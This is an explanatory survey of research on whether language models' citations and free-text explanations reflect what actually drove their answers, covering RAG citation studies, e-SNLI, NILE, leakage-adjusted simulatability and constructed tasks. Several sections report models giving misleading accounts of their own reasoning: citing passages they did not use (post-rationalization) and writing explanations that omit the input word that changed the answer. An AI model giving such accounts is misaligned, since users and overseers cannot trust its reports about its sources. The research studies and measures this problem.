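These experiments used LongCite's 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from GLM-4's labels. Chuang and colleagues also tried starting without those labels, using 11,000 examples whose citations came from an automatic method that deletes random sets of sentences and estimates how much each sentence matters. Citation F1 was then 65.7 before SelfCite and 71.5 after both steps, still below the 73.8 reached with LongCite's labels alone.

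The reward is meant to favour sentences that the model uses, but the test scores come from GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support the statements. The model could therefore score higher just by getting better at finding supporting sentences, even if it doesn't use them.

### When a correct citation is unfaithful

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. It is faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, the citation is correct. But the model could have produced the same output by recalling the fact from training and then looking for a matching document, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

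They tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved passages with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence for the statement, so adding it should not change the citation. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had considered the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

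Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. The control showed that if a passage is already cited for another statement, the model will usually cite it again with or without planted words. Counting every citation of the passage would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect, so they counted only citations attached to the same statement.

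In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. Adding words to relevant but uncited passages changed the citation for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages.

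They also tested three search agents that other teams had built by training the same model with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. None was significantly better than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, but a large improvement is unlikely. The agents also worked from fixed passages, so the training could still help when they do their own searching.

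A citation that moves is still ambiguous. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the planted words are in the altered passage, so the model could be following an instruction to cite text that contains its answer. It might also have read the answer in the Ledger article and then chosen a citation by matching words. In that case the new citation is wrong, but the answer did not come from memory.

### Changing the facts in the source

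In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where a model's answer came from. They replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false number, and answered from memory if it repeats the original.

By this test, the share of claims that came from memory rose with size among five Qwen2.5 models, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion parameters. It was highest for Llama-3.1-8B, at 15.7%. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to their other claims, so the presence of a citation gave users almost no information about where a claim came from.

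These rates depend on how far the new date is from the original. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the rate was 4.6% when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for the standard 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model may process a passage but answer from memory because the new date is implausible, which is different from ignoring the passage. The test covers only claims that contain a number to replace.

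Abbas and colleagues then tested whether a standard automatic check, in which another model judges whether a passage supports a claim, could detect the claims made from memory. It did no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result. They had removed the original date from every passage, so the checker should have detected the contradiction, and apparently it didn't.

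In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed whether the model cited the document. In a question about Uganda's capital, for example, the values at the word "Uganda" had a strong effect and carried a signal that the document mentioned the same country. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. This suggests that matching names can lead the model to cite, through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence comes from one model and very short documents.

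Only Command R+ had special training to cite among the models in these tests, so the results don't show how often LongCite's or SelfCite's models post-rationalize. They do raise doubts about whether SelfCite's reward measures a model's use of the passages it cites. Abbas and colleagues calculated the reward's two parts, drop and hold, for their own models' claims and tested how well each part distinguished claims made from memory from other claims. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, drop averaged 0.59 and hold 0.67. As with repeated words in other erasure tests, removing a passage may change little if the model can also get the statement from memory or another passage.

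### Training models to report influence

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to credit a source only when it had changed their answer. Their method, CREDIT, gives a model a question with a passage, a user's suggestion, the output of a software tool or another AI's answer. If the model gives the answer the source points to, CREDIT removes the source and asks the question four more times. The source counts as influential if the same answer comes back at most once, and as non-influential if it comes back at least three times. CREDIT then rewrites only the last line of the original response to either name the source or read "none", and trains the model on the result.

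Zhou and colleagues scored models by averaging how often they credit influential sources and how often they leave out the others. Random guessing scores 0.50. On user suggestions, training raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86, while eleven leading commercial and open models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions. Training on shuffled labels left the model at chance, so the gain came from more than learning the format. When the model was instead trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see.

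The benefit carried over only partly to kinds of sources that were not in the training data, and training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting other sources. CREDIT also credits a source as a whole, while LongCite and SelfCite identify the sentence behind each statement.

CREDIT and the false-date test can also give different results on whether a model used a source. Suppose a model has learned that Berlin is Germany's capital and reads a document that says so. If it still answers "Berlin" without the document, CREDIT trains it to credit nothing. But if someone changes the document to say "Bonn" and the model then answers "Bonn", the test by Abbas and colleagues would count it as using the document. Such disagreements are probably common, since their 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet followed the altered passages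 for 191 of them. Developers have to choose whether to train models to cite the sources they needed or the sources they followed.

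## Written explanations for sentence inference in e-SNLI

A citation can only point to text that already exists. Sometimes the reason for an answer is a piece of everyday knowledge that the text leaves out, so someone has to write it down. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected such explanations for more than half a million examples of a task called natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels:

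- *entailment*, if the hypothesis follows from the premise
- *contradiction*, if the premise rules the hypothesis out
- *neutral*, if neither is the case

In one example, the premise is that an adult dressed in black is holding a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is *contradiction*, and the annotator's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

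The sentence pairs come from SNLI, an existing dataset. Its makers gave crowd workers image captions and had them write a hypothesis for each label. The workers' habits often reveal the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and a classifier that reads only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right. Camburu and colleagues expected such shortcuts to be less help in producing correct explanations. They trained one network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and another to predict labels from it. On the same 100 test examples, about 7 of the explanations and 66 of the labels were correct. The gap is unsurprising, since guessing gets a third of the labels right and a good explanation usually has to mention something from the premise.

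### How workers wrote the explanations

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using those words. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, to emphasise that the hypothesis goes beyond the premise.

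Automatic checks in the browser blocked explanations that had fewer than three words or copied either sentence. An explanation also had to include at least half of the words the worker had highlighted, plus some other words, because Camburu and colleagues thought a correct explanation would need to connect the key words. They asked for explanations that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" instead of "It cannot be inferred they are women."

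Some workers got past the checks by filling in a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched the dataset for explanations that nearly matched one, and had workers redo those, which made up 11% of the total. They estimated the remaining error rate at 9.62% from a hand-graded sample of 1,000.

The rate was much higher for entailment (19.55%) than for neutral pairs (7.26%) or contradictions (9.38%). An explanation of entailment had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise didn't repeat, but workers often justified only one part, while one reason was enough for the other labels. Many entailed hypotheses also just repeat part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

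### Two ways to train on them

Camburu and colleagues built their models on InferSent, a recurrent network that turns each sentence into a vector. In their predict-then-explain model, a classifier predicts the label from the two vectors, and a decoder then writes an explanation that begins with that label. In their explain-then-predict model, one network writes an explanation without being given a label, and a separately trained network predicts the label from the explanation alone. They also tried a version with attention, which lets the decoder use individual words as well as the sentence vectors.

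| Model | Label accuracy | Sampled explanations correct |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent, no explanations | 84.01% | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Learning to explain did not change the predict-then-explain model's label accuracy, but even when the model chose the right label, only about a third of its explanations were correct. The explain-then-predict models lost more than two points of accuracy but wrote much better explanations.

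Factors other than the order of the outputs may also explain that improvement. Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-then-explain model's settings based only on its label accuracy, but chose the other two models' settings based on how well they predicted the wording of human explanations. Attention accounts for about half of the total gain. Later research on language models has tested output order separately.

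BLEU, a standard automatic measure of overlap in words and phrases, did not reflect how poor the explanations were. The predict-then-explain model scored 22.40, nearly the same as the 22.51 that human explanations of the same examples scored when compared with one another.

Training on explanations helped slightly with other tasks. Camburu and colleagues reused the sentence vectors from the predict-then-explain model in ten tasks, such as classifying reviews and detecting paraphrases. The vectors were significantly better than those from ordinary InferSent on four tasks and worse on one. As a control, they trained InferSent to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of writing explanations. That made the vectors worse on six tasks and better on two, so the benefit did not come merely from learning to generate text.

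The model did not transfer well to other inference datasets without further training. Its accuracy was 53.54% on SICK-E and 57.16% on MultiNLI, which covers many kinds of written and spoken English. Ordinary InferSent scored 53.27% and 57.00%, and its differences from the model's scores are smaller than the variation between training runs. When the model labelled an example correctly, its explanation was also correct 30.64% of the time on SICK-E but only 1.92% of the time on MultiNLI, where most explanations were off-topic or nonsense.

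### Explanations that give away the label

Camburu and colleagues also trained a network to predict the label from a human explanation, without the premise or hypothesis. It was right 96.83% of the time. This label leakage also affects highlights, but it is much stronger with whole sentences.

Workers phrased their explanations differently for each label, so the wording often reveals the label. They often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, and "one cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. Asking for self-contained explanations probably made the labels easier to infer. An explanation does not have to reveal its label, though. If the premise puts a woman in a park, "A woman is a person" supports *entailment* when the hypothesis is that a person is in the park, and *contradiction* when the hypothesis is that the park has no people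 in it.

Leakage is weaker in CoS-E, a set of human explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions. A model that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained to answer from human explanations got 97.67% right on e-SNLI, compared with 85% and 69% on two versions of CoS-E. CoS-E has different answer choices for each question, so the phrasing of an explanation can't reveal the answer in the same way. The later version also offers five choices instead of three, and about 20% of its explanations are duplicates that have nothing to do with the question.

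Camburu and colleagues argued that a correct label from an explain-then-predict model is more likely to rest on the right reasons. Leakage weakens that argument. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) point out in *NILE* that the first network has to work out the label before it can explain the correct one. The second network then only has to recognise the type of explanation. If the explanation contains "just because", the second network can answer *neutral* regardless of the rest. The explanation does determine the answer, but perhaps only through its phrasing.

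### NILE's competing explanations

Kumar and Talukdar's alternative, NILE, writes an explanation for every label before choosing one. It uses three copies of the language model GPT-2, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutral, and each copy is trained only on human explanations for its label. A classifier then scores each explanation, using the sentence pair as well as the explanation itself, and NILE chooses the label with the highest score. Because every pair now comes with all three types of explanation, their phrasing alone no longer reveals the answer.

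The classifier can still make predictions without using the content of the explanations. It could recognise from the phrasing that an explanation is meant to support entailment, then judge from the two sentences alone whether entailment holds. To test for this, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label from a different sentence pair. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content of the explanations had little effect on it.

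They then retrained the classifier to score the right explanation above random ones for the same label. After this, swapping the explanations reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance. The stronger dependence on explanations had little effect on test accuracy, which was 90.7%, against 91.5% for a similar classifier that isn't given explanations.

When Kumar and Talukdar removed the sentence pair and kept only the explanations, the original classifier still got 69.4% right and the retrained one 46.1%. The usual erasure measures, such as sufficiency, would therefore rate the original as more faithful. That rating would be wrong, because the original's predictions mostly didn't depend on the content of the explanations.

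The swapping test also has a gap. A classifier that only checked for matching topics would fail it too, because a random explanation usually mentions different people and objects. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases may remain, but argue that NILE has the advantage of letting researchers look for them by altering the explanations.

### Contradictory explanations

An explanation may look reasonable until the same model contradicts it on a similar input. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such cases in the explain-then-predict model with attention. They started by training a reverse model, which reads a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that might have led to it. Then, for each explanation in the test set, they did the following:

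1. They created contradictory versions, either by deleting "not" or by moving the content into a template for another label.
2. They gave each version to the reverse model with the original premise, and got a new hypothesis.
3. They ran the explain-then-predict model on the new pair and checked whether its explanation exactly matched one of the contradictory versions.

One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted *entailment* and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." Given the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted *contradiction* and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

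The search found 540 distinct contradictions from 9,824 test examples. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses made sense with their premises, which leaves about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.51% of the test set. This probably understates the problem, because the search counted only exact matches. The researchers found no contradictions when they looked by hand.

Camburu and colleagues give two possible reasons for a contradiction: at least one explanation is unfaithful, or the model made at least one of its decisions in a faulty way. The contradiction alone doesn't show which is true. In the snowboarding case, the label came from a network that read only the explanation, so the false statement may well have caused the wrong answer. If so, the explanation would be faithful even though the decision was faulty.

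Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, built a faster search for contradictions that also swaps in opposites and unrelated nouns from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. On WT5-base, a T5 model trained to answer and then explain, it found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI test examples in 40 minutes, whereas the older method took ten days and found them for 2.19%. For NILE, the rate was 3.13%.

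More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On CoS-E, people rated WT5-base's explanations above those of the earlier model CAGE (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but WT5-base gave contradictory explanations on more examples (0.95% against 0.42%). Adding relevant ConceptNet facts to the input lowered NILE's contradiction rate on e-SNLI from 3.13% to 2.42%. WT5-base's rate fell from 12.88% to 11.45%, but not significantly.

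### Adjusting simulatability for leakage

Leakage also inflates simulatability scores, because an observer who reads "just because" can predict *neutral* from that phrase alone. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores leaking explanations separately from the rest.

Their observer is another T5 model, the simulator. For each example, it predicts the answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Let $G_1$ be the group of $n_1$ examples with leaking explanations and $G_0$ the other $n_0$ examples. Let $s_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the simulator predicts answer $i$ correctly from the input and explanation and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i(x)$ be the same for the input alone. The gain within each group, and the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), are

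$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in G_k} \big[ s_i(x,e) - s_i(x) \big], \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. On those, the explanation raises the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 98%. On the other 100, it lowers accuracy from 70% to 50%. The ordinary simulatability score would be 14.2 points, but LAS would be −1, the average of +18 and −20.

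Hase and colleagues applied the score to human explanations and to four ways of training T5:

| Source of the explanations | LAS on e-SNLI | LAS on CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People, explaining the human label | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| T5, explaining without seeing its answer | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| T5, explaining after seeing its answer | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| T5, writing one explanation and then answering | 0.6 | 3.8 |
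| T5, writing an explanation for each answer and then choosing | 6.7 | 10.3 |

The models in the first two T5 rows learn to explain as an auxiliary task. When such a model writes an explanation without its own answer as input, the explanation can support a different answer, which is probably why the scores are negative. A design much like NILE had the best results, scoring about the same as people on both datasets. None of the four designs significantly changed answer accuracy.

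The adjustment makes a large difference. When T5 was given its answer before writing an explanation, the simulator could predict 99.97% of its e-SNLI answers, but the explanations' LAS was no higher than that of human explanations. The drawback is that non-leaking explanations count for half of the score even when they are rare. Hase and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of human explanations in e-SNLI don't leak. This may be why the margins of error are wide, about 4.5 points either way for the best e-SNLI result.

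To check the simulator, three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples. They agreed with it fairly well about which explanations leaked the answer (a correlation of 0.53), but less well about which ones helped (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality were not related to LAS, and leaking the answer was the best predictor of a high rating. People may therefore prefer explanations that tell them little beyond the answer.

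A good LAS score isn't proof of faithfulness, since an explanation can help someone predict the answer without describing how the model reached it.

### Noise and shared input words

Wiegreffe and colleagues used the noise and masking tests described earlier to look for a more direct connection between T5's answers and its explanations. On CoS-E, both outputs held up until the variance of the noise reached 15 and broke down at 20. When asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at 15, but at 20 it only repeated fragments of the question. This is weak evidence of a connection, because both outputs depend on the same encoded text, and noise that strong would probably disrupt them even if they were otherwise unrelated.

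The masking test used gradients to rank the input words by their influence on each output, then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% and retrained the model. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation hurt label accuracy more than masking random words did, and masking those that mattered most to the label likewise did more harm to the explanations. Both results held on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. But separate networks for labels and explanations might also depend on the same words, since any sensible reading of the earlier example relies on "stick" and "empty-handed".

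The explanations seem to match the model's own answers. A separate model given only T5's e-SNLI explanations predicted the correct label 90.5% of the time, about as often as a T5 model of this size does. But a model that has already generated its answer can easily produce a matching explanation, regardless of what caused the answer.

### Inserting a word

In a newer test, researchers insert a random word into the input, a change no annotator could have anticipated, and run the model again. If the answer changes, the word evidently mattered, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

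*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an e-SNLI example with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. The model gave *neutral* a probability of 99.8%. After "building" was changed to "greyish building", it gave *entailment* 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the greyish building. A human reader would find this convincing and have no reason to suspect that the building's colour had changed the answer.

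Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, used this test on models trained with e-SNLI's human explanations. Among the examples where at least one inserted adjective changed T5-large's answer, 47.70% had at least one new explanation that left out the adjective responsible. For BART-large, a similar model, the figure was 57.71%.

Their method, G-TEx, tries to reduce this by giving the model information about which words matter. They train one model to predict only labels and use its attention weights to find the most important words or phrases in each input. They link these in a graph, feed the graph into a second model through an extra layer, and train that model to output the label and the human explanation. With linked phrases, the rate fell from 47.70% to 33.25% for T5-large and from 57.71% to 45.17% for BART-large. G-TEx uses human explanations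 as training targets, unlike some work on SNLI that derives the targets from a model.

The highlights come from the label-only model, so they don't directly show what the final model used. The improvement could also come partly from explanations that repeat more of the input. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could pass this test every time by copying the whole input into its explanation.

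Siegel and colleagues compare how often explanations mention words that changed the answer with how often they mention words that did not. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models consistently gave more faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues also question using human explanations as a guide, since people and language models may solve a task differently.

The benefit of G-TEx varied between tasks. On ComVE, where the model identifies which of two statements goes against common sense, the best T5 version still had unfaithful explanations for 57% of all examples, down from 69%. On e-SNLI, that share fell from 18% to 10%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the G-TEx study, Sun (2026) argues that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task.

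### Recent uses of the dataset

Models now need far fewer explanations than e-SNLI contains. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B, an open language model, on different amounts of e-SNLI. They tested the models on 19 other datasets for inference, fact-checking and detecting errors in summaries. On three of these, people rated explanations from 0 to 1 for how well they justified a correct label. T5 scored 0.68 whether it had trained on 64 examples per label or on the full dataset. OLMo scored 0.64 with 128 examples per label but only 0.41 with the full dataset, the lowest score of the 13 models rated. Yang and colleagues suggest that so much training on one dataset made OLMo forget more general abilities.

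These explanations transferred much better than those from 2018, of which under 2% were correct on MultiNLI. The two studies used different datasets and grading, but most of the improvement probably came from pretraining.

Yang and colleagues also compared e-SNLI with e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations came from GPT-3. With 128 training examples per label, OLMo had a higher average F1 for labels on e-FEVER (63.2) than on e-SNLI (55.7), and people rated its explanations about equally for both. The two datasets also have different tasks, so the higher F1 doesn't show that GPT-3's explanations were better training data.

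Developers can also put a few explained examples in a language model's prompt instead of training on them. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares explanations from different sources on e-SNLI and on ECQA, a commonsense dataset with human explanations for each answer choice. In one set of e-SNLI experiments, the average score across four models was 0.593 with no examples and 0.724 with examples but no explanations. Adding human explanations gave 0.726, and adding the models' own gave 0.711. Human explanations helped more when the researchers chose examples by how faithful the explanations were. Choosing the most faithful by one measure gave 0.762, but choosing the *least* faithful by the same measure gave 0.756, so faithfulness probably wasn't what made the examples useful.

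Researchers also still use the words that workers highlighted before writing their explanations. *ICE* (2026) compares how closely highlights for three language models match the human annotations on e-SNLI with how faithful those highlights are when researchers alter the input. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model, so agreement with people gave essentially no information about faithfulness.

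## Constructed tasks where the right explanation is known

Training on e-SNLI's explanations barely changed label accuracy, and it is hard to tell why from natural data. The explanations may be too poor to help, the model may already have the knowledge in them, or the labels may be enough to learn the task. Researchers can separate these possibilities by inventing a task and choosing the rule behind its labels, which lets them write explanations that are certain to be correct. They can then add errors, split up the information or swap in irrelevant explanations while keeping everything else the same.

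### Targets, inputs and priors

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three roles for explanations in training:

- As a *target*, an explanation is something the model learns to output. This is the auxiliary task in the combined loss.
- As an *input*, it is text the model reads before answering. Explain-then-predict models belong here, because they answer from an explanation they have just generated.
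- As a *prior*, it changes which models the training favours. The contrast requirement from 2007 did this by pushing weight onto highlighted words.

The same information can often play more than one role. Suppose a student is fitting a line to data. A teacher could produce any slope by adding one data point with the right value (a target) or by changing the student's starting assumptions about the slope (a prior).

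Hase and Bansal tested explanations as inputs because, in the studies they reviewed, training models to output free-text explanations had not improved accuracy on the end task. Asking a person to explain every new input would be expensive, and the explanation would often reveal the answer. Their system instead uses a retriever that turns texts into vectors and finds the training explanations closest to the new input. A RoBERTa classifier then receives these explanations along with that input. The system never retrieves an example's own explanation, even in training.

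### A counting task with a hidden rule

Each input in the constructed task is a row of 20 whole numbers. The first number, the *index*, has four other numbers secretly assigned to it: $m$, $n$, $r$ and $d$. The second number, the *indicator*, is 1 or 2. If it is 1, the label is 1 when the row contains more $m$s than $n$s, and 0 otherwise. If it is 2, the same test applies to $r$ and $d$. The explanation lists the index and its four numbers.

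One row has index 962 and indicator 1, and the four numbers in its explanation are 80, 40, 17 and 27. The rest of the row contains 17 seven times, 80 and 27 twice each, and 40 and six other numbers once each. There are more 80s than 40s, so the label is 1.

A learner can infer little about the rule from that label. Even a learner who already knows that the rule is whether one number between 1 and 100 occurs more often than another has 9,900 ordered pairs to consider. In this row, 17 occurs more often than all 99 other numbers, 80 and 27 each occur more often than 97 others, and each of the seven numbers that occur once is more frequent than the 90 that are missing. So 99 + 97 + 97 + 630 = 923 pairs give the correct label. One of them is "more 17s than 27s", which is the rule for the other indicator. Another row with the same index and indicator could rule that pair out, for instance one with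 more 17s than 27s but more 40s than 80s. But each index has only ten training rows, five per indicator, so the learner has only five labels from which to find each pair.

The explanation cuts the 9,900 candidates to two, and the indicator determines which one applies. The model still has to learn to use the indicator and to count, but these skills are the same for every index, so it can learn them from all 5,000 training rows.

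With 500 indexes, RoBERTa got 62.2% of the labels right without explanations (guessing would get 50%) and over 98% with retrieved explanations. Training on 50,000 rows without explanations gave only 87.11%, so explaining a row could cost ten times as much as labelling one and still be a better use of money.

### When the explanations helped

Hase and Bansal varied the set-up of the task and found that this result depends on it. With only a few indexes, and hundreds or thousands of rows for each, the model did as well without explanations as with them. A larger version of RoBERTa was better than the smaller version at working out the rules when there were few of them, but worse when there were hundreds.

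The quality of the explanations also mattered. When the researchers randomly shifted each of the four numbers by up to 2, accuracy fell to about 92%, even with a retriever that always found the right explanations. Splitting the information between two explanations didn't reduce accuracy with a perfect retriever, but reduced it by 6 to 8 points with a trained one. Removing the index from the rows lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%, because the retriever had nothing to match.

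In these tests, an explanation with exactly the right numbers was always available to retrieve. This is rare in natural datasets, so the researchers also tested rows whose indexes had never occurred in training. On these rows, retrieval raised accuracy by 7.6 points when similar indexes had similar hidden numbers, and by 4.3 points when they did not.

A failure particularly relevant to shortcuts occurred when Hase and Bansal changed the training rows so that both pairs always gave the same answer. For index 962, a row with more 80s than 40s would also have more 17s than 27s. Accuracy on the unchanged test rows was only about 75%, which a model would get by answering 1 whenever *either* comparison held. The explanation lists both pairs, and if they always agree in training, no label shows what the indicator is for.

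Listing only the pair that mattered did not help either, even when the two pairs sometimes disagreed. Hase and Bansal suggest that the model treated the two extra numbers as more of the row. A person would take them as an instruction to count those numbers, but the model had to learn that from the training data and didn't.

Retrieving explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on three natural datasets, e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED. In the last two, the model names the relation, such as *spouse*, between two marked words. On the full e-SNLI training set, accuracy was 91.06% without explanations and 91.41% with them. On TACRED, adding explanations to 10,000 examples raised accuracy from 85.51% to 86.14%, which is within the margin of error. Doubling the number of TACRED examples without explanations from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points, which was significant.

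Scarcity may be the problem with SemEval and TACRED, which had only 203 and 169 explanations, but it can't be the problem with e-SNLI, which has more than half a million. Many of the e-SNLI explanations, such as "Not all babies are blonde", state things a pretrained model can be expected to know. In a shorter version of the paper, Hase and Bansal (2022) stress that a model may not need an explanation whose content it already knows or can learn from the labels. They did not establish which of these applies to the natural datasets.

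### Agents that predict explanations

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used explanations as targets and got large gains. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to move around a simulated room with four objects and choose the odd one out. In the two-dimensional version, the objects differ in colour, shape, texture and position. One object is unique in one of these attributes, and in the other attributes the objects come in matching pairs. The agent has to compare all four objects, because each of them can appear unique in some way when only three are considered.

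A program produced two kinds of explanation during training. When the agent was next to an object, the program described it, for example as a red striped triangle in the corner. After the agent chose, the program explained why the choice was right or wrong, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent had to predict these sentences as an auxiliary task, with a weight λ of only 0.033 in the basic tasks. It never received them as input and did not need them at test time.

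In a harder task, only one kind of difference counted in each episode, and the agent had to find out which. It had three practice rounds, and in each it could use a wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture. For instance, it could change one object's colour, choose that object and see whether it earned a reward. The fourth round had no wand and a reward ten times as large. The objects all started out alike in the easy version, but in the hard version they started in matching pairs, so changing one object could make its former partner the odd one out.

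| Task | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, two dimensions | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, three dimensions | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experimenting, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experimenting, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Without explanations, the agents learned almost nothing in the last three tasks, where guessing among four objects would be right 25% of the time. In the first task, they learned to use position and partly learned to use colour, but hardly used shape or texture. Lampinen and colleagues also made a version in which only position and colour mattered, and agents learned it just as fast without explanations as with them. When only shape and texture mattered, explanations still sped up learning considerably.

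Having more to predict does not alone explain the gains. Sentences drawn at random from all possible explanations gave no benefit, and researchers later applied this kind of control to language models. Sentences that were true of the room but ignored what the agent had just done helped it learn the basic task, but only slowly, and did not help in the experimenting tasks. Reconstructing the whole image was neither necessary nor enough for the gains, though it supplies far more information than a sentence.

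Giving the agents explanations as *inputs* did not help, and it reduced the benefit of using them as targets, presumably because an agent can copy a sentence it has just read without learning anything about the objects. This result seems to contradict Hase and Bansal because explanations help in different ways in the two tasks. In the counting task, each index has its own arbitrary numbers, so it helps to look them up. The basic odd-one-out task has one rule, and the hard part is learning to notice shape and texture in an image, which the agent practices by predicting words for them.

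### Choosing between rules that fit the training data

Explanations can also affect what a model learns when the labels fit several rules equally well. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in rooms where the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by using any of the three. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The researchers trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only one feature.

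| Explanations in training | Choices that matched the feature |
|---|---|
| None | colour 55.4%, shape 24.2%, texture 15.4% |
| Colour only | colour 95.5% |
| Shape only | shape 87.5% |
| Texture only | texture 86.2% |

The rewards were the same in all four groups, so the explanations caused the difference between them. This is stronger evidence that explanation training can change the basis of a model's decisions than a rise in accuracy would be. But the agents followed whichever feature the explanations mentioned, so if annotators consistently gave a plausible but wrong reason, training on it could presumably lead a model to use that reason.

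Hase and Bansal's explanations had failed in a similar situation, probably because they listed both pairs of numbers and left the model to work out which pair mattered. The agents' explanations mentioned only one feature, in the same words every time.

However, steering an agent towards shape in general doesn't make each of its explanations faithful. Like human annotators, the program based its explanations on the correct answer rather than on how the agent had chosen. Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether the agent's individual explanations matched its reasons.

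### How many wrong rules an explanation excludes

Both studies suggest that an explanation adds most when the labels leave the rule undetermined or make it hard to find. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, put the first part of this into mathematics. They study chain-of-thought labels, which record the steps that lead to an answer. Take every candidate rule that gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of inputs. For each, find the probability that it matches the true rule on a random input, in both the answer and the steps. The chain-of-thought information, $I$, comes from the wrong rule that is hardest to detect:

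$$I = \min_{\text{wrong rules } h} \big( -\ln P[\,h \text{ matches both the answer and the steps}\,] \big)$$

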